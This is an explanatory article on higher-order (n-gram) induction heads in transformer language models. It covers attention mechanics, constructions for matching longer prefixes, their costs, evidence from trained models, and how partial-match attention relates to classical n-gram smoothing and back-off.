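# Longer-prefix matching and n-gram induction heads

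## What an induction head does and why one matching token is often too few

An induction head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or a fragment of a word) and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story introduces Orla Venn and later repeats the name Orla, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict Venn next. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes such heads as a central copying mechanism of transformer language models.

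The simplest induction heads compare only the current token with earlier text, while others compare the two, three or more most recent tokens. The number of tokens compared, including the current one, is the head's prefix length k, so ordinary induction has k = 1. Longer prefixes matter because most tokens in ordinary text can be followed by many different tokens, so the current token alone is a weak guide to which one comes next.

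### How attention moves information

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Inside a transformer, each position in the sequence has a vector, or list of numbers, that begins as an encoding of the token at that position. Every layer then adds to this vector. In the Anthropic paper *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel through which later layers can read what earlier layers wrote. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into its prediction.

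Attention heads carry information from one position to another. Each layer contains several heads working side by side, and each head computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The query at the current position t and the key at some position j, no later than t, determine how much attention t pays to j. The head takes the dot product of the two vectors, which is large when they point the same way, and passes the results through a function called the softmax:

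$$a_{t,j} = \frac{\exp(\text{query}_t \cdot \text{key}_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{i \le t} \exp(\text{query}_t \cdot \text{key}_i / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. The attention weights a are positive and add up to one. The head uses these weights to average the values, then adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at position t. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the head reads from, while the values determine what information it takes from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study these two functions separately.

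Induction relies on two properties of the softmax. It exaggerates differences between scores, so a key whose scaled score is 5 points above another's gets about 148 times its weight, and it gives equal weights to keys with equal scores.

### Induction with one matching token

If each word and the full stop is one token, the text "Orla Venn arrived. Then Orla" has six tokens, and the model has to predict the seventh.

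In the first step, a previous-token head in an early layer attends from each position to the one before it and writes that earlier token's identity into the current position. Position 2, which holds "Venn", now also carries the information that "Orla" came before it. Position 3, which holds "arrived", carries the information that "Venn" came before it.

A second head, in a later layer, uses this information. This matching head is what researchers usually mean by "induction head". Its query at position 6 encodes the current token, "Orla". Its keys encode what the previous-token head wrote, which is the token *before* each position. The key at position 2 therefore encodes "Orla" and matches the query. The key at position 1 does not match, even though the token there is "Orla". So the head attends to position 2, copies the token there, and raises the probability of "Venn".

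An induction head works because its keys are shifted by one place, so that each key represents the preceding token. As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) point out in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the identity of the attended token has almost no effect on whether the head attends to it, and matters only for what the head copies. The rule works for any pair of tokens, which is why Elhage and colleagues could observe it on repeated strings of random tokens that no training text would contain. When the current token has not appeared earlier, the heads they studied attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute nothing.

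This arrangement needs two layers because the matching head uses the output of a head in an earlier layer. A single layer can do the task, but *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a proof that a one-layer, one-head transformer would need an exponentially larger hidden dimension than a two-layer one. The earlier head doesn't have to be a previous-token head. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a head that attends to earlier copies of the current token and copies their *positions*. The matching head then attends one position later.

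### Two earlier matches, two different successors

In the pattern "A X B … C X D … A X", each letter stands for a token. An example is "Anna said yes. Tom said no. Anna said", which a reader expects to continue with "yes".

A head with k = 1 compares only X, here the word "said". The keys at B and D both encode X as the preceding token, so their scores are equal. The softmax gives B and D equal weight, and the head promotes "yes" and "no" equally. A preference for recent text could break the tie, but in this example it would favor the wrong token.

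With k = 2, the ambiguity disappears. The head compares the pair A X with the two tokens before each candidate. B follows A X, which matches in both positions. D follows C X, which matches only in the second, so D is a partial match. Heads vary in how much weight they give to partial matches, but B now scores higher than D.

Matching two tokens requires more information in both the keys and the query. The keys must record two preceding tokens instead of one. The query at the final X must contain both X and the A before it. Something earlier in the network has to collect these tokens, for instance one head that attends one position back and another that attends two back.

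Such ties are common in ordinary prose. A word like "the" may occur a hundred times in a chapter with dozens of different successors, and a head that matches only "the" spreads its attention over all of them, even in a sentence that repeats an earlier one word for word. Trained models favour longer matches. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) measured attention in Mistral-7B as it processed novels. Tokens that followed a one-token match received 1.71 times the usual attention for their distance, compared with 3.80 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after three or more.

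Elhage and colleagues raised the possibility of matching more than one token when they first described induction heads in 2021. In the two-layer model they analyzed, the first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, but also, more weakly, to the current token and the token two back. They added in parentheses that other two-layer models develop a head that attends a bit further back, presumably so that "some heads can match back further". In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues wrote that more complex terms in the computation of queries and keys can produce heads that match on more than the preceding token. They also observed that as induction heads become more sophisticated, earlier heads shift information into the induction heads' queries as well as their keys, which a two-token comparison requires.

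These remarks had little effect on how researchers looked for induction heads, and the reason lies partly in the standard test. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It must attend to the token that induction says comes next, and it must raise that token's probability. The usual induction score measures the attention half of this definition. For N random tokens followed by the same N tokens again, *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (2026) writes it as

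$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=N+1}^{2N-1} a_{t,\,t-N+1}$$

which is the average attention from each token in the second copy to the successor of the same token in the first. That paper uses N = 50 and averages over 40 sequences; *Copy-Paste Language Models* counts any head above 0.3 as an induction head.

The score is almost useless for measuring how long a prefix a head matches. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, 50 random draws contain a repeated token only about 2 per cent of the time. In nearly every trial, then, each token occurs once per copy, so matching one token leads to the same position as matching five. A head that required five matching tokens would miss only the first 4 of the 49 positions in the average. To distinguish it from a head that matches one token, we need text in which the same token follows different tokens, as in the example of Anna and Tom.

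The forum post *Some common confusion about induction heads* also warns against equating this behavioural definition with the two-head circuit of 2021. That circuit is the minimal way to produce the behaviour, but a head that passes the test may use a more complicated circuit, including one that matches a longer prefix.

### The order-k induction head and what it computes

Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, turned the idea into a definition. Write the input as $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$, with $x_T$ the current token. A head is an order-k induction head if its attention from position T to position n is at its maximum exactly when

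$$x_{n-1} = x_T,\quad x_{n-2} = x_{T-1},\quad \dots,\quad x_{n-k} = x_{T-k+1}$$

The head attends most to positions whose k preceding tokens match the last k tokens of the input. With k = 1, only the first equation remains, and the definition describes ordinary induction. The definition constrains only where attention is highest, so a head that gives substantial attention to partial matches still qualifies if full matches get more.

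Such a head may find several full matches, and they need not agree about what comes next. The natural thing to do is count. The in-context k-gram estimator takes every earlier occurrence of the last k tokens and reports how often each token s came next:

$$\hat{P}_k(s) = \frac{\text{number of positions } i \text{ with } x_i = s \text{ and } (x_{i-k}, \dots, x_{i-1}) = (x_{T-k+1}, \dots, x_T)}{\text{number of positions } i \text{ with } (x_{i-k}, \dots, x_{i-1}) = (x_{T-k+1}, \dots, x_T)}$$

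The positions i run from k + 1 to T. "In-context" means that the counts come from the text in front of the model and not from its training data. Here is the count for a sequence of 17 tokens:

A X B C X D A X B C X D A X E A X

| k | Last k tokens | What followed them earlier | Estimate for the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | B, D, B, D, E | B 2/5, D 2/5, E 1/5 |
| 2 | A X | B, B, E | B 2/3, E 1/3 |
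| 3 | E A X | no earlier occurrence | undefined |

Matching two tokens instead of one removes D, which only ever followed C X. Matching three leaves no candidates. A longer prefix is more specific but also rarer. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion different pairs, and most of them never occur in a given document, let alone twice.

An order-k head needs no separate mechanism for this count. Suppose that every full match receives the same score and everything else a lower one. As all the scores are multiplied by a growing constant, the softmax drives the weight on everything else towards zero and divides the attention equally among the full matches. In the second row of the table, each of the three matches gets a third, so the head averages two Bs and one E, and this average is the estimate. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024)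 uses the name "statistical induction heads" for heads that count over all earlier occurrences in this way, mainly in the case k = 1. The count becomes exact only in the limit, as the constant goes to infinity. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) shows that with scores of ordinary size, partial matches also affect the prediction.

Counting is close to the best any predictor can do on sequences from a random Markov chain. In a Markov chain of order k, the next token depends only on the k tokens before it, through a fixed table of probabilities. If that table is drawn uniformly at random, the optimal prediction for a sequence generated from it is the k-gram estimate with one extra count for every token in the vocabulary. This addition, a form of smoothing, moves some probability to continuations that have not yet occurred. With the six tokens A, B,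 C, D, E and X and the three matches for k = 2, B gets (2 + 1)/(3 + 6), or 1/3, E gets 2/9, and each of the other four gets 1/9. Markov chains have become a standard test bed for induction heads largely because the optimal prediction is known exactly.

### One number, several names

A head that matches k tokens and copies the next one uses a run of k + 1 tokens. This has caused much confusion because some names are based on the number of matched tokens and others on the length of the whole run.

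In the older convention, which Edelman and colleagues follow, an n-gram language model predicts each token from the n − 1 tokens before it, so a bigram model has k = 1 and a trigram model has k = 2. The "conditional k-gram model" of Rajaraman and colleagues conditions on k tokens rather than k − 1.

*In-Context Language Learning* (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses both conventions. In its term "n-gram head", n counts only the matched tokens. Given "A B C … A B", a 2-gram head attends to C, so k = 2 and the head gathers the statistics of a 3-gram model. The paper also describes probes, which are small networks trained to read n-gram counts out of a model's internal vectors. For these, n also counts the token after the match, so a 2-gram probe has k = 1.

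| Term | Used by | Prefix length k |
|---|---|---|
| induction head; first-order induction head | Elhage and colleagues; *What One Cannot, Two Can* | 1 |
| kth-order induction head; conditional k-gram model | Rajaraman and colleagues; *What One Cannot, Two Can* | k |
| k-gram counting on order-k Markov chains | D'Angelo and colleagues | k |
| n-gram head | Akyürek and colleagues | n |
| second-order induction head | Akyürek and colleagues | 2 |
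| n-gram probe | Akyürek and colleagues | n − 1 |
| n-gram model (bigram, trigram) | Edelman and colleagues | n − 1 (1, 2) |
| match length m | Oskin | m |

"Order" is the more consistent term, since in all of these papers it means the number of tokens that the prediction depends on. Rajaraman and colleagues mention "long-prefix induction head" as another name for the higher-order kind, but that name doesn't specify the prefix length. The "k-hop" induction head is a different generalisation, in which k is the number of successive look-ups. Each look-up starts from the token that the previous one returned, and may match only a single token.

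## How a position collects several preceding tokens

Before a head can match k tokens, heads in earlier layers must copy the k preceding tokens to every candidate position to form the keys, and the k − 1 preceding tokens to the final position to form the query.

The same heads run at every position, so one set of heads can supply the tokens for both the query and the keys. Suppose that after they run, each position holds its own token and the k tokens before it. In "A X B C X D A X" with k = 2, position 3 then holds B, X and A (newest first), position 6 holds D, X and C, and position 8 holds X, A and D. The query at position 8 uses its two newest tokens, X and A. Each key skips the newest token and uses the two before it, which are X and A at position 3 and X and C at position 6. Both tokens match at position 3, so the induction head copies B, the token that position 3's key skipped.

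A single attention layer cannot do this for texts of every length. Rajaraman and colleagues prove it with a sequence of triples, each made of the token 2, a bit from one list and a bit from another, followed at the end by the tokens 2 1. A head with k = 2 would look up what followed "2 1" earlier, which is the second list's bit wherever the first list has a 1. The prediction can therefore be used to tell whether the two lists ever have a 1 in the same place. To find this out, two people holding one list each must exchange about as many bits as the lists are long, a classic result in communication complexity. One attention layer combines the lists only through a few sums per head, so its heads and vector dimensions must together grow almost in proportion to the length of the text. The bound is loose in practice, since for a layer with 16-bit numbers and the 12 heads and 768 dimensions of the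 smallest GPT-2 model, it rules out only texts longer than about 38,000 tokens.

### One head for each lag

The most direct design puts k heads in the first layer, one for each lag from 1 to k. The lag-r head must attend to the token r places back, whatever the tokens are. In the construction of D'Angelo and colleagues, its attention score is a large constant at distance r and zero at every other distance, so the softmax puts almost all the weight on that token.

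The heads must also write their tokens into separate parts of the position's vector. If a lag-1 and a lag-2 head used the same part, the prefixes "A X" and "X A" would produce the same sum. Rajaraman and colleagues represent each of the S tokens in the vocabulary as a one-hot vector, with a single 1 and S − 1 zeros, and give every lag its own block of S numbers. The matching head compares each block of the query with the next block of the key, which produces the shift by one place. Each matching token adds to the score. Two attention layers are enough for any k if the first has k heads.

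Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, build a similar circuit for a more general task, in which each token depends on k earlier "parent" tokens at fixed positions that need not be adjacent. Matching the last k tokens is the special case in which the parents are the k preceding tokens.

Their construction avoids the shifted comparison. At every position except the last, the heads copy the parents of the token at that position, while at the last position they copy the parents of the token still to come. For ordinary prefixes, the heads look back 1 to k places everywhere except at position T, where they look back 0 to k − 1 places. The query and the keys then hold corresponding tokens in the same blocks. This works because the model makes only one prediction, at a position fixed in advance. A language model predicts at every position,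 so each position has to serve both as a query and as a candidate for later queries, which the shifted comparison allows.

### Heads in series

Extra layers can replace extra heads. In "the cat sat", a previous-token head in layer 1 copies "the" to the position of "cat" and "cat" to the position of "sat". A second previous-token head, in layer 2, can then copy "the" from the position of "cat" to the position of "sat". That position now holds both preceding tokens, so a matching head in layer 3 can work with k = 2. Researchers have found heads in series in a transformer trained on formal languages.

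Repeating this step adds one token per layer, but Rajaraman and colleagues show that the number of tokens can instead double with each layer. After layer 1, every position holds two tokens, its own and the one before, so a head in layer 2 can attend two positions back and copy both. In "the cat sat on", the position of "on" holds "sat on" after layer 1, and the position of "cat" holds "the cat". Attending from "on" to "cat" brings all four words together. A head in layer 3 that attends four positions back extends the window to eight tokens.

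To match k tokens, a position needs a window of k + 1 tokens, made up of its own token and the k before it. Collecting them takes ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ layers with one head each, where the brackets mean rounding up, and the matching head needs one more layer. The paper's theorem gives ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ as the total, which seems to leave out the matching layer. For k = 1, that total would allow induction with one layer, but the paper's own circuit has two.

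Parallel and serial heads also combine. Two heads in layer 1 with lags 1 and 2 give a window of three tokens, and two heads in layer 2 that look back 3 and 6 places extend it to nine. Four heads in two layers thus collect eight preceding tokens. In general, a layer with H heads can multiply the window by H + 1. Rajaraman and colleagues prove that this is close to the best possible for a transformer that consists only of attention layers. If such a model has L layers, with $H_\ell$ heads in layer ℓ, its last layer cannot contain an order-k induction head when

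$$\prod_{\ell=1}^{L-1} (H_\ell + 1) \le k - 2$$

With one head per layer, this excludes k = 4 and above from two-layer models, and k = 6 and above from three-layer models.

The proof assumes that the attention of the collecting heads depends only on positions. The paper supports this with a model trained with k = 1, whose first-layer attention hardly changed across 100 test sequences. Attention varied more between inputs with larger k, so the assumption is least secure there, where the bound matters most. The bound also applies to the matching head's attention pattern, so it doesn't rule out a model making the same predictions without an order-k head.

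### One head that averages several tokens

A recent-tokens head attends to all k tokens and writes a weighted average of them. Equal weights would lose the order, since "A B" and "B A" have the same average, so Rajaraman and colleagues use powers of 3. The newest token in the prefix gets weight 1, the one before it 3, the next 9 and so on, all divided by their sum. For k = 3, the prefix "A B A" becomes 10/13 A + 3/13 B. Of the weights 1, 3 and 9, only 9 and 1 add up to 10, so A must be the oldest and the newest token, with B between them.

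Powers of 2 would also give every prefix its own average, and the paper uses them in its informal sketch. With powers of 3, each weight is more than twice the sum of all smaller weights, which makes different prefixes easier to tell apart.

The matching head needs two of these averages. The query uses u, which covers the current token and the k − 1 before it. The key uses v, which covers the k tokens before a candidate position. With $e(x)$ for the one-hot vector of token x, they are

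$$u_T = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} 3^{i}\, e(x_{T-i}), \qquad v_n = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{k} 3^{i-1}\, e(x_{n-i}), \qquad C = 1 + 3 + \dots + 3^{k-1}$$

The two are equal exactly when all k tokens match.

However, attention compares vectors by their dot product, which is a poor test of equality. For example, if k = 2 and the input ends in "A B", then u = 0.75 A + 0.25 B. An earlier "A B" gives an identical v and a dot product of 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625. An earlier "A A" gives v = A and a dot product of 0.75, so the wrong prefix scores higher because its vector is longer.

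Layer normalization, a standard operation that rescales the vectors inside a transformer, removes this problem. If u and v both have length 1, their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them, which reaches its maximum of 1 only when they point the same way. And because the weights in each average add up to one, two averages that point the same way must be equal. (Ordinary layer normalization also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. The construction stores each vector together with its negative, which makes the mean zero.)

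For the query "A B", the cosines are:

| Earlier prefix | Average v | Places that match | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| A B | 0.75 A + 0.25 B | both | 1 |
| A A | A | older | 0.95 |
| A D | 0.75 A + 0.25 D | older | 0.9 |
| B A | 0.75 B + 0.25 A | neither | 0.6 |
| D B | 0.75 D + 0.25 B | newest | 0.1 |

The full match scores highest, as it should, but the order of the other prefixes is odd. A prefix that shares only the older token scores 0.9, while one that shares only the newest token scores 0.1. "B A", which has the right tokens in the wrong positions, scores six times as high as "D B".

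Only very sharp attention can compensate for this. To give the full match 100 times the weight of "A D", the head has to multiply the cosines by about 46 before the softmax. With parallel lag heads, a factor of 4.6 is enough, because each matching place can add a whole point to the score. The gap between the cosines also shrinks about ninefold with each additional token. If all the tokens in the prefix are different, getting the same 100-to-1 ratio between a full match and one that differs only in the newest token takes a factor of about 420 for k = 3, 3,800 for k = 4 and 25 million for k = 8.

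A long text makes matters worse, because it can contain hundreds of partial matches whose weights add up.

### From three layers to two

Rajaraman and colleagues use this encoding to obtain their main result, that a transformer with three layers and one head per layer can compute the in-context k-gram estimate for any k. The head in layer 1 writes u at every position, the head in layer 2 writes v, and the head in layer 3 compares the two.

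Positions near the beginning of the text have too few tokens before them. Position 2, for example, has only one, so its average is that token alone. If the token is A, the average is the same as if the position followed "A A". The construction therefore gives each position an extra number that is larger from position k + 1 onwards, and the matching head uses this number to exclude earlier positions.

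*What One Cannot, Two Can* shortens the circuit. Computing v does not require u, so two heads in layer 1 can write both averages in parallel, and the matching head moves to layer 2. The paper's main theorem then removes one of the layer 1 heads. The remaining head writes only v, and an MLP rebuilds u from v. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the part of a transformer layer that transforms each position's vector independently.

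The MLP can do this because the two averages at any position contain nearly the same tokens, except that u has the current token where v has the oldest. Suppose k = 2 and the text ends in "A B C". At the position of C, the head has written v = 0.75 A + 0.25 B, and the MLP has to produce u, the average for "B C".

It first isolates the oldest token. Subtracting 0.25 from every entry leaves 0.5 for A and nothing for B, and a standard function called ReLU sets the entries that have become negative to zero. Layer normalization then rescales the entry for A to 1. For longer prefixes the threshold is $(3^{k-1} - 1)/2C$, the combined weight of all the tokens except the oldest. The oldest token always exceeds it, and no other token can. Next, the MLP triples v, removes the oldest token and adds the current one:

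$$u_n = 3v_n - \frac{3^k}{C}\, e(x_{n-k}) + \frac{1}{C}\, e(x_n)$$

In the example this gives 2.25 A + 0.75 B − 2.25 A + 0.25 C, which is 0.75 B + 0.25 C, as required.

Putting the largest weight on the oldest token allows a single threshold to pick that token out here. The constructions that compute u and v with separate heads don't need this and would work equally well with the largest weight on the newest token. Partial matches on the newest token would then score 0.9.

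"Two layers" in this theorem means two attention layers. The construction puts three MLP layers between them, or two if the model also applies layer normalization to the queries and keys. A standard transformer has one MLP with a single hidden layer there, so the theorem allows more computation between the two heads than a standard two-layer model does.

### What each wiring costs

The table compares the constructions for a vocabulary of S tokens and a text of T tokens. The last column gives the precision that keeps the error in the predicted probabilities on the order of 1/T.

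| Wiring | Attention layers, including matching | Heads before the matching head | Numbers per position | Bits per parameter grow with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lag heads | 2 | k | (k + 2)S + k + 1 | log T |
| Series with doubling | ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ + 1 | ⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ | at most 2k(S + 1) + S | log T |
| Averages in successive layers | 3 | 2 | 6S + 3 | log T + k |
| Averages side by side | 2 | 2 | 6S + 3 | log T + k |
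| One average, with u rebuilt by the MLP | 2 | 1 | 6S + 3 | log T + k |

For k = 8, parallel wiring needs eight heads before the matching head, doubling needs four, and averaging needs one or two. With ten tokens in the vocabulary, the vectors have 109 entries in the parallel construction, up to 186 in the serial one, and 63 in the averaging ones. Averaging saves space because it records the order of the tokens in the size of the entries instead of in separate blocks. However, it requires more numerical precision, so the bits per parameter have to grow in proportion to k.

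*What One Cannot, Two Can* also compares parameter counts. Its single-head circuit has

$$9(3 + 6S)^2 + (S + T)(3 + 6S)$$

parameters, whatever the value of k. The three-layer version has 15 in place of the 9. With S = 10 and T = 100, that comes to about 43,000 and 66,000 parameters. By the same count, the k-head construction of Nichani and colleagues has about 241,000 for k = 3 and 1.09 million for k = 8. This exaggerates the price of parallel heads, though. Their model gives every position in the text its own one-hot vector, so its size grows with the square of T even when k is small.

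None of these constructions is realistic for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, 6S + 3 is 300,003 entries per position, about 390 times as many as in the smallest GPT-2 model. A real model has to represent its tokens in far fewer dimensions, so their vectors overlap and small differences between scores are harder to preserve. This should hurt the averaging constructions most, because their scores for full and partial matches can differ by very little.

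### What trained models do

A representation theorem establishes that suitable weights exist. Training may find different weights or fail to find any that work.

Rajaraman and colleagues found that a two-layer transformer with one head per layer came close to the optimal loss on Markov chains up to order 4, and a three-layer one did so up to order 8, the highest they tried. Edelman and colleagues had earlier reported that models with single attention heads did no better than bigram prediction (k = 1), which suggested that the number of heads was a hard limit, but Rajaraman and colleagues trained their models for longer. The orders they reached are higher than their bound permits for order-k heads in attention-only models, probably because these transformers also had MLPs and layer normalization. The low loss doesn't show which wiring the models learned, since several of those described above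 would produce the same predictions.

*What One Cannot, Two Can* provides more direct evidence in attention maps from a two-layer, single-head model in the style of GPT-2, trained on random Markov chains of order 3. In the first layer, each position attended almost only to the three tokens before it. The weight rose with distance, so the token three places back received the most. The second layer's attention closely resembled the pattern of an ideal head with k = 3.

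This matches the single-head construction's prediction that the first layer has a recent-tokens head that computes v and favours the oldest token. The evidence for the exact weights is weaker, since many other increasing sequences would also preserve the order of three tokens. An attention map also cannot show whether the MLP rebuilds u by the steps in the proof. The task was very small, with a vocabulary of two tokens and therefore only eight possible prefixes.

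Models with enough heads can use a separate head for each preceding token. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer models with k heads per layer, for k = 2 and k = 3, and each first-layer head learned to attend to a single lag. The same happened when the parents were the preceding token and a token about halfway back to the start of the text, so the parents do not seem to need to be adjacent. The researchers had to start the heads from slightly different random weights, because identical heads receive identical updates and never specialise. D'Angelo and colleagues also found separate lag-1 and lag-2 heads in models trained with k = 2, including a standard transformer with MLPs and layer normalization.

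In these small experiments, how a position collects preceding tokens seems to depend on the number of heads in the first layer. If there is one head for each lag, each head specialises in one lag, whereas a single head averages over several preceding tokens. Larger models have many heads and layers, so they could use either arrangement or a mixture. For example, a two-layer model trained on web text contains a recent-tokens head.

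The data may also affect which token gets the most weight. In the order-3 experiment, each prefix had its own independently drawn table of next-token probabilities, so a partial match gave no information about the next token, and weighting the oldest token most did not hurt prediction. D'Angelo and colleagues also trained models on chains in which prefixes with the same newest token tend to have similar continuations. In those models, the matching head gave more weight to agreement on the newest token than on the older one, the opposite of the powers-of-3 encoding. Ordinary text is probably more like these chains, since the last word usually constrains the next one more than the word before it does.

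There is not yet a theoretical explanation of how training produces any of these wirings for longer prefixes. Nichani et al. and *What One Cannot, Two Can* prove convergence only for k = 1, in simplified models.

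## How the matching head weighs full and partial matches

The definition of an order-k induction head requires full matches to get the most attention but doesn't specify how much partial matches get. D'Angelo and colleagues worked this out for the circuit with one lag head per preceding token. Partial matches affect the prediction unless the attention scores are very large. They often improve it because they act as smoothing, much like the methods speech-recognition researchers devised in the 1980s for word sequences too rare to estimate reliably from counts.

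### From agreement to attention

Number the places in a prefix from the newest token backwards, so that place 1 holds the newest token and place k the oldest. The matching head has a weight $\beta_r$ for each place r. For an input $x_1, \dots, x_T$, each position i from k + 1 to T gets the score

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r \, [x_{i-r} = x_{T-r+1}]$$

where the square bracket equals 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. The score is therefore the sum of the weights at the places where the prefix before position i agrees with the current prefix. The softmax turns the scores into attention weights $a_i$, and the head adds up the attention on each token s:

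$$a_i = \frac{e^{\text{score}_i}}{\sum_{j=k+1}^{T} e^{\text{score}_j}}, \qquad \hat{P}(s) = \sum_{i\,:\,x_i = s} a_i$$

Because the exponential of a sum is a product, each matching place multiplies a position's attention by $e^{\beta_r}$, which is about 7.4 when the weight $\beta_r$ is 2.

Suppose k = 2, both weights are 2, and a text has one full match, one partial match and ten positions that match at neither place. The full match scores 4, the partial match 2 and each non-match 0, which give exponentials of 54.6, 7.4 and 1. The exponentials sum to 72 across all twelve positions, so the full match gets 54.6/72, or 76 per cent, of the attention.

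| Share of attention | Weights 2, ten non-matches | Weights 2, a hundred non-matches | Weights 4, a hundred non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | 76% | 34% | 95% |
| Partial match | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| All non-matches together | 14% | 62% | 3% |

A single non-match gets very little attention, but a long text contains many of them, and together they can receive more attention than the full match. Larger weights restore the full match's share. A head's selectivity therefore depends on the text as well as on its weights.

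### Large weights count, small weights mix

The 17-token sequence from the earlier counting example, A X B C X D A X B C X D A X E A X, shows what happens in between. With k = 2, three positions follow the full match A X and hold B, B and E. Two follow C X, where only the most recent token matches, and both hold D. For the other ten, neither token matches. The table gives the head's prediction as percentages.

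| Both weights | A | B | C | D | E | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 7 | 33 |
| 1 | 8 | 39 | 5 | 14 | 20 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 58 | 1 | 8 | 29 | 3 |
| 4 | under 0.1 | 66 | under 0.1 | 1 | 33 | under 0.1 |
| Infinite | 0 | 67 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |

When the weights are zero, the head's prediction doesn't depend on the prefix and simply reflects how common each token is. As the weights grow, the prediction approaches the in-context 2-gram estimate of two thirds for B and one third for E.

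Very large weights do something different when the text contains no full match. The highest score then belongs to the best partial matches, and the head divides its attention among those. With k = 3, for instance, the current prefix E A X has no earlier occurrence. A head with large equal weights attends to the two positions that follow D A X, where two of the three places agree, and predicts B and E with equal probability. (The first A X has only two tokens before it, so position 3 is not a candidate.)

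At ordinary weights the head mixes several counts at once. To see which ones, suppose that all the weights equal β and write $\gamma = e^{\beta} - 1$. A full match with k = 2 contributes

$$e^{2\beta} = (1 + \gamma)^2 = 1 + \gamma + \gamma + \gamma^2$$

One can read the four terms as four separate contributions. The position contributes 1 simply for being in the text, γ for matching the newest token, another γ for matching the older token, and γ² for matching both. A partial match contributes only 1 + γ, and a non-match only 1. Sorting all the contributions by type splits the prediction into four ordinary counts. In the 17-token example with β = 2, γ is 6.39, and the split is:

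| Positions counted | Number | Contribution each | Share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All positions | 15 | 1 | 8% |
| Newest token matches | 5 | 6.39 | 17% |
| Older token matches | 3 | 6.39 | 10% |
| Both tokens match | 3 | 40.8 | 65% |

D'Angelo and colleagues prove the general version. Let M stand for any set of places, including the empty set and the set of all k places, and |M| for the number of places in it. Let $K_M$ be the number of positions that agree with the current prefix at every place in M, whatever happens at the other places, and $K_M(s)$ the number of those positions that hold the token s. Then

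$$\hat{P}(s) = \frac{\sum_{M} \gamma^{|M|} K_M(s)}{\sum_{M} \gamma^{|M|} K_M}$$

With unequal weights, $\gamma^{|M|}$ becomes the product of $e^{\beta_r} - 1$ over the places in M.

### Interpolation and back-off

Counting word sequences in a corpus runs into the same difficulty as counting them in a prompt, which is that long prefixes seldom recur. A plain count also gives zero probability to every continuation that has not yet occurred. Jelinek–Mercer smoothing, a method from 1980, mixes the estimates for all prefix lengths:

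$$P_{\text{JM}}(s) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \lambda_i \hat{P}_i(s), \qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k} \lambda_i = 1$$

Here $\hat{P}_i$ is the estimate from the last i tokens, and $\hat{P}_0$ is the overall frequency of each token. For k = 1, the matching head computes exactly this kind of mixture, with one part from the positions that match the current token and one part from all positions.

D'Angelo and colleagues contrast the head, whose mixing weights λ change with every text, with a Jelinek–Mercer model that uses the same weights for all prefixes. Only the simplest version of Jelinek–Mercer does this. Chen and Goodman, in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, describe versions that group prefixes by how often they occur and fit a separate weight for each group on held-out text. These versions can also rely more on a long prefix when there is more evidence for it. The head does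 this without any fitting, because a count with no matches drops out of the sum and a count with many matches takes a larger share.

The other difference is that Jelinek–Mercer smoothing shortens a prefix only by dropping its oldest tokens, while the head also counts matches with gaps. For k = 4, the head mixes 16 patterns of agreement, and only five of them (counting the empty one) are unbroken runs that end at the newest token. Matches with gaps also have a classical counterpart in the "skipping" models that *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* (Goodman, 2001) tested on business news. Goodman's example is the phrase "Show John a good time", when a text contains "Show Stan a good time" but nothing about John. Dropping the oldest words leaves "a good", which is little help in predicting the next word, whereas skipping the name leaves "Show … a good", which matches the phrase about Stan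 and so predicts "time".

Skipping models with four preceding words gave a modest improvement. It was largest with about 10 million words of training text and smaller with 284 million, presumably because exact matches had become more common. A skipping model is more flexible than the head because it can fit a separate weight for every pattern. The head has only k weights, so its individual weights for places 1 and 3 determine how much a match at both counts.

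Katz back-off handles rare prefixes with a rule instead of a mixture. For a prefix u and the same prefix without its oldest token, u′, Katz (1987), in *Estimation of Probabilities from Sparse Data*, uses

$$P(s \mid u) = \begin{cases} d \cdot \dfrac{C(us)}{C(u)} & \text{if } s \text{ has followed } u \\[2mm] b(u) \, P(s \mid u') & \text{if it has not} \end{cases}$$

where C counts occurrences, d is a discount that is smaller than 1 for low counts, and b(u) makes the probabilities add up to one. D'Angelo and colleagues describe the head with very large weights as the limit in which hard back-off appears. The resemblance holds when the whole prefix is new, since both methods then turn to shorter matches. It breaks down when the prefix has occurred before. Katz makes the decision separately for each next token, so in the 17-token example D would still get some probability after A X, by way of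 the shorter prefix X. The head with very large weights gives D nothing.

The two methods can also disagree about which shorter match to use. With equal weights, a position that agrees only at the older place scores as high as one that agrees only at the newest, but back-off always drops the older tokens first. To rank longer unbroken matches first, the head must give each place more weight than all older places combined.

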